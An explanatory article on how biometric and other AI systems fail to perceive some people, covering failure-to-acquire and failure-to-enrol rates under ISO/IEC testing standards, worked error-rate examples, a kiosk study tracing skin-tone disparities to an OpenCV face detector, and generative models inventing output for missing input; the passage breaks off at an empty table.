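# Measuring when an AI system cannot perceive some people at all

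## What does it mean for an AI system not to perceive a person?

A failure to perceive occurs when a person is present but an AI system forms no usable representation of them. This differs from misidentifying the person or mishearing their words, because the system makes no judgement about who they are or what they said. Engineers who test biometric systems (systems that recognise people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice) have long counted such cases, and *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gave them separate rates. Similar failures occur in speech recognition and in language models that take images as input. Accuracy figures often leave out failures to perceive.

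A kiosk for processing travellers is a simple example. The traveller stands on a floor marker and faces a camera, and software has to find the face and take a photograph good enough for recognition. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two such kiosks, both already in limited use. One of them failed to take an acceptable photograph of 44 of the 624 volunteers. The kiosk had no usable photograph of those 44 people to compare, so it did not mistake them for anyone else.

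The same thing happens to real passengers. In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which a camera at the boarding gate photographs each passenger and software searches for a match in a gallery of people expected on the flight. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports on visits to airports in June 2019. Some cameras did not take a picture at all, and others did so only after the passenger had walked away and come back. Airline staff sent passengers to the desk for a manual check. If the passenger holds a visa, the departure is then recorded only through the airline's passenger list, and the authorities may later inquire whether that person overstayed.

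### Where a person can drop out

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for testing biometric systems, describes a sequence of steps that most of these systems share. A sensor captures an image or signal. Software locates the face, finger or voice within it, checks whether the sample is good enough, and reduces it to a set of distinctive, repeatable measures called features. It then compares those features with one or many stored references to produce a score, and a decision rule turns the score into a match or a non-match. Some systems run the steps in a different order or lack one or more of them.

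An airport gate system can be unable to identify a traveller even before they reach the airport. The system builds its gallery from photographs that the government already holds, and a first-time visitor may have none. If there is a photograph, a recent marriage or a typing error in the passenger list can break the link to it, or it may be so poor that the software extracts no features from it. Testers use the term "failure to enrol" when a system cannot create a stored reference for a person under its enrolment rules. Grother and colleagues call a missing photograph an operational failure and an unusable one a biometric failure. The distinction is useful to whoever has to fix the problem, but in both cases the search at the gate cannot succeed.

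Some failures happen at the sensor. A camera may miss someone who is outside its field of view, or freeze until somebody reboots it. Typical contact fingerprint sensors lack the resolution for the fine ridges of very young fingers, and in old age stiff skin or arthritis can keep a finger from lying flat. Sometimes staff send a very tall or very short passenger to the desk without trying the machine, because they expect trouble.

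The next step is nominally to locate the face, but many cameras take a picture only after software has found one, so a miss at this step looks like a broken camera. Sunglasses alone can cause a miss. The kiosk that lost 44 volunteers used two older classifiers, one for frontal faces and one for eyes, from OpenCV, a free and widely used software library. Cook and colleagues say that buyers of biometric systems generally do not ask how well the face detector performs.

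The quality check discards pictures below some threshold. The definition of failure to perceive matters here because the system may have a picture of the person (the failing kiosk took many) and still treat it as unusable. The threshold is also adjustable. Mansfield and Wayman point out that stricter quality control can reduce the number of wrong matching results while increasing the number of people from whom the system gets nothing. An operator can therefore improve a matcher's accuracy figure by turning more people away before the matcher runs. Software that looks for masks and other attempts at impersonation can have a similar effect when it wrongly flags a real face.

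A system may accept a picture and still extract no features from it. Grother and colleagues write that the system then rejects the passenger's boarding attempt, "possibly silently". Testers call it a failure to acquire when either capture or feature extraction leaves nothing fit for comparison.

A system can make an ordinary error about someone, meaning a wrong output about an input it did process, only after that person has passed all of these stages. A false match wrongly declares two samples to be from the same person, and a false non-match wrongly declares them to be from different people. During the 2019 visits, a NIST researcher saw a false match at a gate when a camera captured airline staff standing nearby and the system matched them to a passenger.

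A false non-match and a failure to acquire feel much the same to a passenger turned away at the gate. But a false non-match leaves a photograph and a score below the threshold, both of which an engineer can study, while a camera that fails to take a picture may leave no record.

### Rejection, silence and fabrication

When a system fails to perceive someone, what people notice depends on what the system outputs. The most helpful output is an explicit rejection, such as a "no face found" message, because the person can then take off a hat, try again or ask for help, and the operator can count the messages.

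A silent miss goes unnoticed because the system returns only the faces it found, and nothing in its output marks the one that is absent. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested cameras on small groups of people walking through together. Arun Vemury, who leads the department's biometric testing, told Defense Daily that the camera errors were failures to detect or photograph everybody in the group. Counting such misses requires an independent list of who was there. At a boarding gate the passenger list can serve, and Grother and colleagues suggest subtracting the number of passengers verified from the number listed. The result is only an upper limit on the number of misses, because it also includes people whom the matcher rejected and people whom the airline let board using paper documents.

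A silent miss does not always hurt the person missed. Some systems check that a person is *not* on a list, such as a casino's list of compulsive gamblers. If such a system fails to capture a listed person, that person may get in, depending on the operator's policy.

Generative models have added a third form, in which the system produces a plausible output without having taken in the input. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran several versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings that contained no speech. On 42 clips of room tone, the large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% and some output, sometimes only a full stop, for every one. Nobody was speaking in those clips, so the model didn't fail to perceive a person, but the results show what it does when the signal is missing.

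In 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text, which appeared more often when a larger share of the recording had no voice in it, as is common in aphasia. In the examples the paper prints, Whisper mostly transcribed the real words well and then added sentences that nobody had spoken.

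Images produce the same pattern. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, questions about pictures without including the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. Asadi and colleagues warn that a patient's skin photograph could fail to upload and the model could still suggest melanoma. Models can avoid this behavior. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave blank images to nine models with public weights. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%.

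Zolkepli argues that transcribing silence as a plausible sentence is worse than returning an error message, because no downstream step can distinguish that sentence from a real transcript. Fabricated output also causes problems for measurement, because it is logged as a processed case and may be counted as a success unless someone checks it against the original recording or picture.

### Why the distinction changes the numbers and the remedy

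An error rate calculated only from the people a system managed to process leaves out those it failed to perceive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 travellers approach a gate, the camera obtains usable pictures of 930, and the matcher wrongly rejects 9 of those. The conditional error rate, which divides errors by the cases the system processed, is 9 in 930, or about 1%. The end-to-end failure rate is the share of everyone who should have been served who did not get the right result, whatever the cause. Here it is 79 in 1,000, or 7.9%, because it also counts the 70 travellers without usable pictures. Both rates are correct, so a vendor can truthfully quote the smaller one.

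The DHS tests show that capture and matching fail at different rates. In the 2022 round, several algorithms matched 99% of the images that the cameras captured, and most errors came from the camera, according to Defense Daily. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reported that three quarters of the errors in the 2021 round arose at photo capture and one quarter at matching.

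An attempt is one try at presenting oneself to a system, and a transaction is the whole series of attempts the system allows. In Mansfield and Wayman's example, a system allows three attempts, and any mixture of failures to acquire and false non-matches across all three keeps the rightful user out. The false *reject* rate is calculated over transactions and includes failures to acquire. The similarly named false non-match rate is calculated over comparisons, so it leaves out anyone who never reached a comparison.

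Grother and colleagues run into the same problem with their results. They define a miss rate per search, call it naive because it assumes that every traveller was photographed, and then define a second rate per traveller. Their report uses the per-search rate throughout because they had only stored pictures to work from. Their finding that the best algorithms would let at least 99.5% of travellers board on a single presentation to the camera therefore applies only to travellers whom a camera had already photographed.

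Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debate about AI tends to assume a system works and moves straight to whether it is fair. People who compare matching errors between groups can make this assumption without noticing. If the camera fails to capture most members of one group, the system may still appear to serve that group well, because the matching error rate counts only the few who reach the matcher.

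The remedy also differs, because a better matcher does nothing for someone whose face never reaches it. Sirotin and Vemury (2021), presenting the DHS tests, suggest adjusting the lighting, moving the camera and asking people to take off their glasses. Their data were match scores from 148 combinations of camera and algorithm, not counts of people missed, so applying this advice to capture failures is an extrapolation, though bad lighting probably affects capture too. Replacing the face detector can also help, as it did when Cook and colleagues tried a newer one on stored photographs. People can remove glasses and hats in some settings, but they cannot change their skin colour or age. For anyone the system still misses, the operator needs a fallback, usually a human. Cook and colleagues note that checking identity by hand is inconvenient and may itself introduce errors.

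### Three kinds of test

Biometric standards recognise three kinds of test, which differ in how much of the recognition process they cover. A technology test runs algorithms on a fixed, stored collection of samples, so anyone can repeat it and compare products on equal terms. The NIST study, a test of this kind, simulated 567 flights of 420 passengers each and searched the galleries with 132,931 photographs taken at departure. Such a test can detect a failure to extract features from a photograph, because the search then returns no high score and counts as a miss, but it overlooks any passenger for whom no photograph exists. Vemury is quoted in Nextgov's *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration* (2023) as saying that from the NIST evaluations "you don't realize that cameras are a problem". Vemury runs the competing kind of test and has an interest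 in saying so, but the NIST report also acknowledges that it will not tell an airline which camera to buy.

A scenario test puts volunteers in front of a complete system in a simulated setting. The kiosk study was one, and DHS has run yearly rounds at a facility in Maryland since 2018. Because the testers know who stood before the camera, they can detect silent misses by looking for people with no record. They can also film each interaction and measure volunteers' skin with an instrument to help trace causes. These tests require a building, staff and paid volunteers. The volunteers may be the weak point, since Mansfield and Wayman warn that volunteer crews can under-represent people with unusual features or physical disabilities, who are plausibly among those a sensor is most likely to miss.

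An operational test measures the live system with its own users in its own setting. It gives the most accurate picture of how the system performs at a particular airport, but few of the results apply to other airports. Testers often cannot be sure who was at the sensor, privacy rules limit what they may learn about the users, and measuring can disturb the result. The system's logs can also make it look more accurate than it is. Mansfield and Wayman found that some vendors' software records a sample only if it matches the enrolled one, which hides false non-matches. They advise testers to have staff write down failures to acquire that the system would not log.

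## How does biometric testing count people it cannot capture or enrol?

The advice to write down failures by hand belongs to a set of rules that testers have developed since about 2000. Mansfield and Wayman drew up their best practices because tests over the previous two decades had used contradictory methods, sometimes within a single organisation. Their 2002 edition revised a first issue from February 2000. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, followed in 2006, and a second edition replaced it in 2021. The standard keeps much of the 2002 wording but often has "shall" where Mansfield and Wayman wrote "should". Conforming is voluntary, but a tester who skips a required step cannot claim to conform.

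### What each rate counts

ISO/IEC (2021) defines the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) as the share of acquisition attempts that fail, whether at the sensor, in locating the face or finger, in extracting features or at the quality check. The rate also includes people who cannot present the body part that day, for instance because of an injury.

If testers logged where each attempt failed, they can split the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) into a failure-to-capture rate (FTC), for attempts in which the capture process failed, and a failure-to-extract rate (FTX), for attempts in which feature extraction failed. ISO/IEC allows other splits, such as one that separates quality rejections, and gives no formula for the parts, so readers have to check what the tester divided by. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the camera fails 40 times and the software then extracts nothing from 48 of the 960 pictures.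 FTC is 4%, and FTX is either 5% of the pictures taken or 4.8% of all attempts. FTA is 8.8% either way, so adding 4% and 5% would give the wrong total.

The denominator of FTA has changed. Mansfield and Wayman divided by transactions. *Fast computation of the performance evaluation of biometric systems* (2012), which summarises the standard as it stood before 2021, divides by attempts, and the 2021 edition does the same but also allows a rate per transaction. The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose 100 people use a gate that allows three tries. Ten get no usable picture on the first try, four of those ten fail again on the second, and three of the four also fail on the third. The matcher recognises everyone else. The gate failed to acquire in 17 of 114 attempts, or 14.9%, but only three people never gave a usable picture, so the rate per transaction is 3%.

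The rate per attempt measures how well the equipment works, and the rate per transaction measures the share of visits that end in failure. Neither is quite a share of people if some people use the system more than others. Mansfield and Wayman warn that averaging over attempts gives more weight to heavy users and people who need several tries. ISO/IEC suggests weighting each person's errors in inverse proportion to their number of attempts.

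The failure-to-enrol rate (FTE) measures failures at an earlier stage, when the system creates a person's stored reference. Mansfield and Wayman define it as a share of the population, while the 2021 standard divides failures by enrolment transactions. The two definitions agree when each person enrols once, as ISO/IEC recommends. They differ if a tester treats each of a person's ten fingers as a separate enrolment, which the standard also permits. Someone with one unreadable finger then adds one failure in ten transactions, even if the real system needs only two fingers and would have enrolled that person.

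ISO/IEC requires the failure-to-enrol rate to include people who lack the required body part, whose samples are too poor, or who cannot reliably match their new reference when they try it out. The rate depends heavily on how strict the quality check is, how many tries people get and how long they may take, so testers must report this enrolment policy alongside it. Mansfield and Wayman found it almost impossible to enrol people wearing glasses on one face system, so they asked volunteers to take their glasses off. This sensible precaution could have hidden failures, so they also recorded how many people wore glasses, which allowed the failure-to-enrol rate to include that number.

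People who fail to enrol are then excluded from the main figures. ISO/IEC bars testers from using their later attempts to measure acquisition or verification, except through the generalised rates explained below. Strict enrolment therefore removes difficult cases before anyone measures the other rates. According to the standard, stricter quality requirements at enrolment raise FTE and improve matching.

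| Rate | A failure is | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to capture (FTC) | the capture process fails | attempts |
| Failure to extract (FTX) | a captured sample yields no features | captured samples or attempts |
| Failure to acquire (FTA) | no features fit for comparison, for any reason | attempts, or transactions |
| Failure to enrol (FTE) | no stored reference under the enrolment policy | people, or enrolment transactions |
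| False non-match (FNMR) | a person's sample does not match their own reference | completed comparisons |
| False reject (FRR) | the system rejects a truthful claim, for any reason | transactions |

### What testers may leave out

All of these rates depend on a complete record of attempts. Mansfield and Wayman recommended recording every attempt, including failures to acquire, and ISO/IEC made this a requirement. Testers may exclude data only for causes they fixed in advance, and not on the basis of comparison scores. They must document formal criteria for discarding samples, and report both the criteria and the number discarded. The standard's example is a rule to exclude any fingerprint with a captured area under 0.25 square centimetres.

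The ban on looking at scores prevents a mistake that even an honest tester can make. Suppose a test compares 1,000 pictures of people with their own references and produces 30 false non-matches. The tester looks through those 30 pictures, finds that 20 are blurred, and removes them as bad data. The false non-match rate falls from 3% to about 1%, and the report shows 20 exclusions. But the tester never checked the 970 successes for blur. If 80 of those were also blurred, a blur rule fixed in advance would have removed 100 pictures, leaving 10 errors in 900 comparisons, or 1.1%. The error rate would be nearly the same, but the report would show that a tenth of the pictures were unusable by the tester's own standard.

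Testers can legitimately exclude some attempts. If a volunteer presents the wrong finger at enrolment, testers remove that attempt but must record that it happened. It is harder to classify a volunteer who types in a code and walks off before the scanner has taken an image, because real users do this too, and a blank image from an impatient user might fairly count as a failure of the system. ISO/IEC asks for objective criteria in advance so that different staff decide such cases the same way.

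A conforming report on enrolment must give the failure-to-enrol rate (FTE), and one on acquisition must give the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA). A report on matching or verification must give both or state that they are unknown, so a vendor can publish a conforming matching result with no information about who never reached the matcher. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complain that academic papers and press coverage often discuss accuracy without stating whether they mean false negatives, false positives or failure to enrol.

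ISO/IEC also deprecates single-number summaries such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. These summaries are computed only from comparison scores, so they leave out everyone who has no score.

### Combining the rates

Because FNMR counts only completed comparisons, it has to be joined with FTA to show how often the system turns away its rightful users. Take a system that allows one attempt per transaction and consider *N* truthful claims. The system fails to acquire *N* × FTA of them and rejects those people. It compares the remaining *N* × (1 − FTA) and wrongly rejects a share FNMR of these. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives the false reject rate:

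FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

Mansfield and Wayman give a longer version of the formula, with an extra term for systems that partition their database by sorting stored references into bins and searching only one. A person whose sample is assigned to the wrong bin cannot match their own reference. Without partitioning, the extra term is zero and the formula reduces to the short one.

Two invented systems each handle 10,000 truthful claims. Both have the same false match rate, because otherwise the one with the looser threshold would have an unfair advantage in a comparison.

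| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| FTA | 1% | 7% |
| FNMR | 3% | 1% |
| People not acquired | 100 | 700 |
| People compared | 9,900 | 9,300 |
| False non-matches | 297 | 93 |
| Total turned away | 397 | 793 |
| FRR | 3.97% | 7.93% |

B's false non-match rate is a third of A's, but B turns away twice as many people at the gate. B would have to cut its FTA to 3% to match A. The assumed 7% is not extreme, since the failing kiosk that Cook and colleagues tested lost 7.1% of its volunteers. Mansfield and Wayman's variance formula for one transaction per volunteer gives that figure a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 9%.

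Failures to acquire also lower the false accept rate, because an impostor whom the camera misses cannot match anybody. For a single attempt, the false accept rate is FMR × (1 − FTA), where FMR is the false match rate. If both systems have an FMR of 0.1%, the false accept rate is 0.099% for A and 0.093% for B. A camera that never worked would have a false accept rate of zero, but it would reject every user. Mansfield and Wayman therefore advise buyers who compare systems to plot false rejects against false accepts, since both rates include acquisition failures.

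The formula covers only one attempt. If each failure were a matter of chance, independent of the last, B's false reject rate over three attempts would be the cube of the single-attempt rate, or 0.05%. At the other extreme, if the same people failed every time, the rate would stay at 7.93%. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to measure the rates on real transactions with several attempts.

### Adding the people who never enrolled

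The false reject rate still leaves out people without a stored reference, since they have no claim to make. The usual remedy is to treat each of them as enrolled and then rejected at every later visit. For one attempt per transaction this gives the generalised false reject rate:

GFRR = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FTA + (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × FNMR

The last two terms add up to the share of people who enrolled multiplied by the false reject rate, so GFRR = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FRR. Because a person gets through only by passing every stage, the rate can also be written as 1 − (1 − FTE) × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FNMR).

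Enrolment can overturn the ranking again. Suppose system A fails to enrol 5% of people and system B only 0.5%, perhaps because B's enrolment staff are more patient. Of 10,000 people, A fails 500 at enrolment and about 377 at the gate, a GFRR of 8.8%. B fails 50 at enrolment and about 789 at the gate, a GFRR of 8.4%. A is worse than B on FNMR, better on FRR and slightly worse on GFRR, with the same equipment throughout.

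The generalised false accept rate depends partly on the test design. In ISO/IEC's example of a scenario test, people who fail to enrol take no further part. A false match then needs two enrolled people, one who presents a face and one who owns the reference, so the formula is FMR × (1 − FTA) × (1 − FTE)². In a technology test on stored samples, the person presenting need not have enrolled, because the photograph already exists, so one of the (1 − FTE) factors drops out. With an FTE of 5%, this difference alone would make the same matcher's generalised false accept rate about 5% higher, in relative terms, in the technology test.

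ISO/IEC recommends but does not require generalised rates for comparing systems with different failure-to-enrol (FTE) or failure-to-acquire (FTA) rates. Testers who report generalised rates must explain how they calculated them. A generalised rate is close to the end-to-end failure rate if the volunteers resemble the people the system is meant to serve. It does not account for any fallback or include people who could not join the test at all.

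### Moving failures from one column to another

A stricter quality check lowers the matching error rate but raises the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA). Suppose a test has 10,000 pictures, and the matcher wrongly rejects 0.5% of the 9,000 good ones, 10% of the 700 mediocre ones and 50% of the 300 poor ones. Without a quality check, it wrongly rejects 2.65% of all the pictures. If a check excludes the poor pictures, the matcher wrongly rejects only about 1.2% of the rest, but 3% of the original pictures now count as failures to acquire.

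| Quality check accepts | FTA | FNMR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 2.65% | 2.65% |
| Good and mediocre pictures | 3% | 1.19% | 4.15% |
| Good pictures only | 10% | 0.50% | 10.45% |

All three rows use the same matcher. Tightening the check cuts the matcher's published error rate by a factor of five but roughly quadruples the number of people turned away. The strictest setting discards the pictures of 1,000 people, 780 of whom the matcher would have recognised.

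There are still good reasons to have a quality check. Mansfield and Wayman note that noisy images sometimes produce spurious matches, which is a security problem. A live system that refuses a picture can also ask for another. ISO/IEC observes that stricter thresholds encourage people to present themselves more carefully, so a strict check that allows several tries might reject fewer people in the end than a lax one. The table cannot show this because it assumes one picture per person. Testers have to measure how often a second picture succeeds, using real people.

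Several rules make the results harder to game. Testers must calculate FTA, false match and false non-match rates at the same quality setting, so they can't combine matching errors from a strict run with acquisition failures from a lax one. Reports must state the thresholds used and, if different, those recommended for the intended application. Testers should finish any tuning before data collection starts. Time limits need the same treatment, since a camera allowed thirty seconds will fail less often than one allowed five. Where time limits differ between systems, ISO/IEC suggests plotting FTA against the time allowed.

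The weak point is that vendors influence the choice of setting. Mansfield and Wayman thought the vendor "probably best placed" to judge the trade-off. Under the 2021 text, vendors may advise on it, but testers are still meant to set quality thresholds in line with vendor advice. Vendors do know their products best, but they also advertise them, which can give them a reason to favour settings that improve the advertised rate.

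### When the missed person gets through

A system can also wrongly admit a person it misses, as with the casino's list of gamblers. In such systems the person claims, openly or by implication, not to be in the database. Mansfield and Wayman give the example of a welfare scheme that admits only people who have not already enrolled. The system searches all existing references for a duplicate and admits the applicant if it finds none. Under a lenient policy, it also admits applicants whom the scanner cannot capture.

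For a search like this, ISO/IEC describes a typical convention that counts a failure to acquire as a search that found no candidate. The system then misses an enrolled person at a rate of approximately FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR. The formula is the same as before, but the person now benefits from being missed. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka make this point about searches for passport and visa fraud, where more false negatives help the fraudster and harm the system's owner.

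Suppose 10,000 people who are already enrolled try to register a second time with systems A and B, and treat the rates as before.

| Operator's policy for people not acquired | Duplicates that pass system A | Duplicates that pass system B |
|---|---|---|
| Let them in | 397 | 793 |
| Send them to staff, who detect every duplicate | 297 | 93 |

B is worse than A under the lenient policy but much better under the strict one. However, the strict policy also sends honest applicants to the desk, 70,000 per million with B and 10,000 with A. Whether that is acceptable depends on the desk, and in practice its staff will miss some duplicates.

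Failure to capture also reduces false alarms. ISO/IEC gives an approximation for the share of people outside the database whom a search wrongly flags: (1 − FTA) × (1 − (1 − FMR)^N), where N is the number of references. With 100,000 references and a false match rate of one in a million, A would wrongly flag 9.4% of honest applicants and B 8.9%. B's rate is lower only because it captures fewer of them and so runs fewer searches. The standard permits the approximation only where test data support it, because some fast search methods do not behave like N separate comparisons.

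People on a watchlist also have a motive to avoid capture. The ISO/IEC standard does not cover deliberate subversion, so its failure-to-acquire rate is measured on people who are not trying to defeat the sensor. That rate probably understates how many people on a watchlist would avoid capture.

### Scoring a template that does not exist

The same problem arises in tests on stored images when the software returns an error instead of a template, the set of features it would use for comparison. The tester must then decide what to do with the thousands of comparisons planned with that template.

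A biometric test can leave these people out of its error rate or count them as false non-matches. For example, in a test of 1,000 pairs of images, each pair from one person, the software might fail to make a template for 20 pairs and wrongly reject 10 of the rest. Leaving out the 20 failures gives a false non-match rate of 10 in 980, or about 1%. Giving each missing template the lowest possible score, so that it never matches anything, raises the rate to 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

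Scoring failures as non-matches removes most of the reward for refusing hard images. A refused image counts as the same error as a failed match, and attempting it would sometimes produce a correct match. A small incentive to refuse remains, because a template that matches nothing cannot produce a false match. The drawback is that the resulting rate mixes matching errors with failed extractions, and a reader cannot tell how much comes from each unless the tester also reports the failures separately.

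Under the ISO/IEC standard, testers leave failures to acquire out of the false non-match rate but include them in the false reject and generalised rates. For searches, the typical generalisation treats a person who failed to enrol as someone who never appears on a candidate list. NIST's airport study scored failed extractions in a similar way.

NIST's tests of fingerprint software also count failures separately. NIST's *DoD-Provided Dataset #1*, part of an evaluation of latent prints (the kind left on surfaces), lists failures alongside the number of attempts. The software made a template from all 5,257 search prints and all 5,289 comparison images. Another table counts searches that produced no candidate list, including those that never ran because the search print had no template. For a system with such failures, adding up the tables would count them twice.

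A test that records no failures does not show that the true failure rate is zero. Under a rule of thumb in the ISO/IEC standard, when *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.06% for 5,257 prints. This limit is somewhat optimistic if several prints came from the same person, since those trials are not independent. It also applies only to prints already collected, so the test did not cover the sensor or the people using it.

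Failures can distort statistics other than error rates. NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card*, updated in June 2026, lists the size of the templates that one company's fingerprint software produces. The figures exclude cases in which the software reported a failure, and a separate column counts them. Without that column, a reader would see only normal template sizes, even if the software had failed on the hardest images.

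### People whom a liveness check rejects

Software that looks for masks and other impersonations is often called a liveness check. ISO/IEC calls it presentation attack detection and lists it among the steps that can reject a sample during enrolment, verification and identification.

The 2021 standard's list of failures to acquire does not mention genuine users whom the liveness check rejects. The definition seems to cover them, since the system ends up with no features fit for comparison, but a tester could easily record these rejections as security results and leave them out of FTA. If system A had a liveness check that wrongly stopped 2% of the genuine users it captured, counting those rejections would raise its false reject rate for a single attempt from 3.97% to 5.9%.

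ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing standard for liveness checks, defines non-response rates for presentations where the check returns no result. It keeps these separate from wrong results, and has one non-response rate for genuine users and another for attacks. Separate rates are useful because an attack that gets no response usually fails, as the operator wants, while a genuine user who gets no response can't get through. A report that gives only the share of genuine users wrongly classified as attacks would leave out those who got no response.

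## What have controlled tests found about who is not captured?

A failure-to-acquire rate gives the share of people a system missed, but not who they were. To find that out, testers have to know who stood in front of the camera and record something about each person. Cook and colleagues did this in their kiosk test, then traced most of the failures to a single piece of free software.

### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

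Each volunteer used both kiosks, first System A and then System B (the paper does not name the makers). Volunteers knew that the test imitated fast identification of travellers, but not how the kiosks worked. System A ran without staff. System B had an operator who started the capture and told the volunteer when it had finished, but answered no questions. Each kiosk tried to take one photograph that passed its own quality check.

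System A failed with 2 people (0.32%) and System B with 44 (7.05%). One person failed on both kiosks, one on A only and 43 on B only. If the kiosks were equally good, the 44 people who failed on only one should have split about evenly between them, and the chance of a split this uneven is below one in a billion. Everyone used the kiosks in the same order, which is a weakness in the design, although practice on one kiosk should, if anything, have helped people on the next.

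The volunteers reported their own age, sex, height and race. Staff measured skin lightness with a colorimeter, which shines a standard light on the skin and records how much is reflected. They averaged one reading from each temple to get a value on the L* scale, where lower numbers mean darker skin. Two reviewers checked the images, and the videos where necessary, to record who wore glasses or a head covering at each kiosk.

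System B's failures were very uneven:

| Trait | Group with the lowest failure rate | Group with the highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Head covering | none: 4.59% | wearing one: 24.05% |
| Skin lightness | L* 53.7 to 55.2: 0% | L* 21.1 to 33.4: 17.74% |
| Glasses | none: 3.26% | wearing them: 15.38% |
| Age | 31 to 45: 4.40% | 61 and over: 11.31% |
| Self-reported race | White: 4.02% | Black: 9.40% |
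| Sex | women: 4.82% | men: 9.59% |
| Height | up to 64 inches: 5.73% | over 70 inches: 9.23% |

The paper's table of counts seems to have its "with" and "without" columns swapped. It lists 545 people with head coverings and 79 without, and 429 people with glasses and 195 without. But a 24.05% failure rate among 545 people with head coverings would mean 131 failures, and the kiosk failed to capture only 44 people in total. Swapping the columns gives 19 failures among 79 people with head coverings and 25 among 545 without, and 30 failures among 195 people with glasses and 14 among 429 without. Both pairs add up to 44.

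Some of the groups are small. A rate of 17.74% fits 11 failures among 62 people, which would be the darkest-skinned tenth of the volunteers. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 10% to 29%. If the lighter group also had about 62 people, its true rate could be as high as 5%, even though the measured rate was 0%. The two ranges do not overlap, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

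### Separating skin from glasses and age

Raw rates mix causes together. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, for example, so a system that fails on glasses will appear to fail on age. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each trait changes the odds of failure while holding the others constant. They started with all seven traits in the table and kept a trait only if it improved the fit by enough to justify the added complexity. Four survived. With the published coefficients, the model for System B is:

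log-odds of failure = −4.23 − 0.63 × lightness + 1.90 × head covering + 1.92 × glasses + 0.52 × age

Skin lightness and age are measured in standard deviations from the average, and headwear and glasses are 1 if worn and 0 if not. Someone of average age and skin lightness, with a bare head and no glasses, has log-odds of −4.23, which is a 1.43% chance of failure. Glasses multiply the odds by about 6.8, raising that person's chance to 9%. Each standard deviation of darker skin multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The predicted failure rate rises from 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03% for the darkest.

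That range understates the problem for many people, because it describes someone without glasses or a hat. The same coefficients imply that the system would fail to capture a person with the darkest skin in the sample who wore glasses more than a third of the time. That figure is a rough extrapolation, because few volunteers were in that position and the model assumes that the effects of skin and glasses add up on the log-odds scale. The raw failure rate for the darkest group, 17.74%, is much higher than the modelled 8.03% partly because the raw group included people in hats and glasses.

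Race, sex and height all dropped out of the model. Once the model included measured skin lightness, self-reported race did not improve the prediction enough to be kept. This makes physical sense, since a camera responds to reflected light. But the result does not show that race made no difference. The selection rule penalizes every added coefficient, and race, which the researchers had merged into Black, White and Other, needs two coefficients while lightness needs one. With only 44 failures to explain, the analysis could easily have missed a modest separate effect of race or sex.

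*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) describes a study in which Black volunteers had more false non-matches than White volunteers. Poor capture of less reflective skin explained the difference better than race did, and the effect varied between cameras. In another study that the paper describes, Black volunteers also had a higher false match rate than White volunteers, but variation in skin tone did not account for it. A test that records only skin tone or only race can therefore misattribute the cause of errors.

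### Tracing the fault to the face detector

Cook and colleagues suspected System B's face detector, which uses two OpenCV classifiers called Haar cascades. A Haar cascade slides a window across the image and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, looking for patterns such as dark eye sockets above lighter cheeks. It works in stages, each of which adds up the results of several comparisons, and it discards the window as soon as a stage's total falls below a threshold.

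To test the suspicion, they ran three free detectors on stored photographs: OpenCV's Haar cascade for frontal faces, a detector from the Dlib library that relies on the directions of edges in the image, and a neural network that runs inside OpenCV. A detection counted only if the box the software drew included both eyes, the nose and the mouth.

The detectors ran on two sets of photographs of the same volunteers. The first was the enrolment photographs, for which people stood before a grey background with a neutral expression and no hat or glasses. The second was the 622 photographs that System A had accepted. System B's accepted photographs would have been a poor choice because they already excluded the people it failed on.

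| Detector | Missed faces, enrolment photographs | Missed faces, System A's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The OpenCV detector missed 2 people in the enrolment photographs and 52 in the kiosk photographs, and the kiosk result was close to System B's live failure rate. A developer who tested it only on tidy portraits would have had little reason to worry. The neural network found every face in both sets. Zero misses in 622 photographs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.5%, which is still far below the other two. The network was not new, since its model files date from 2018 or earlier.

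The researchers then fitted the same kind of regression to the misses of the OpenCV and Dlib detectors. The paper's abstract reports that the failure rate rises from 0.28% to 24.34% between the lightest and darkest skin. That range is for the OpenCV detector on System A's photographs, and the live kiosk's modelled range is much narrower. The table shows the predicted failure rate at each end of each trait's range, with the other traits held at their average or, for hats and glasses, at "none".

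| Trait | System B, live | OpenCV on System A's photographs | Dlib on System A's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
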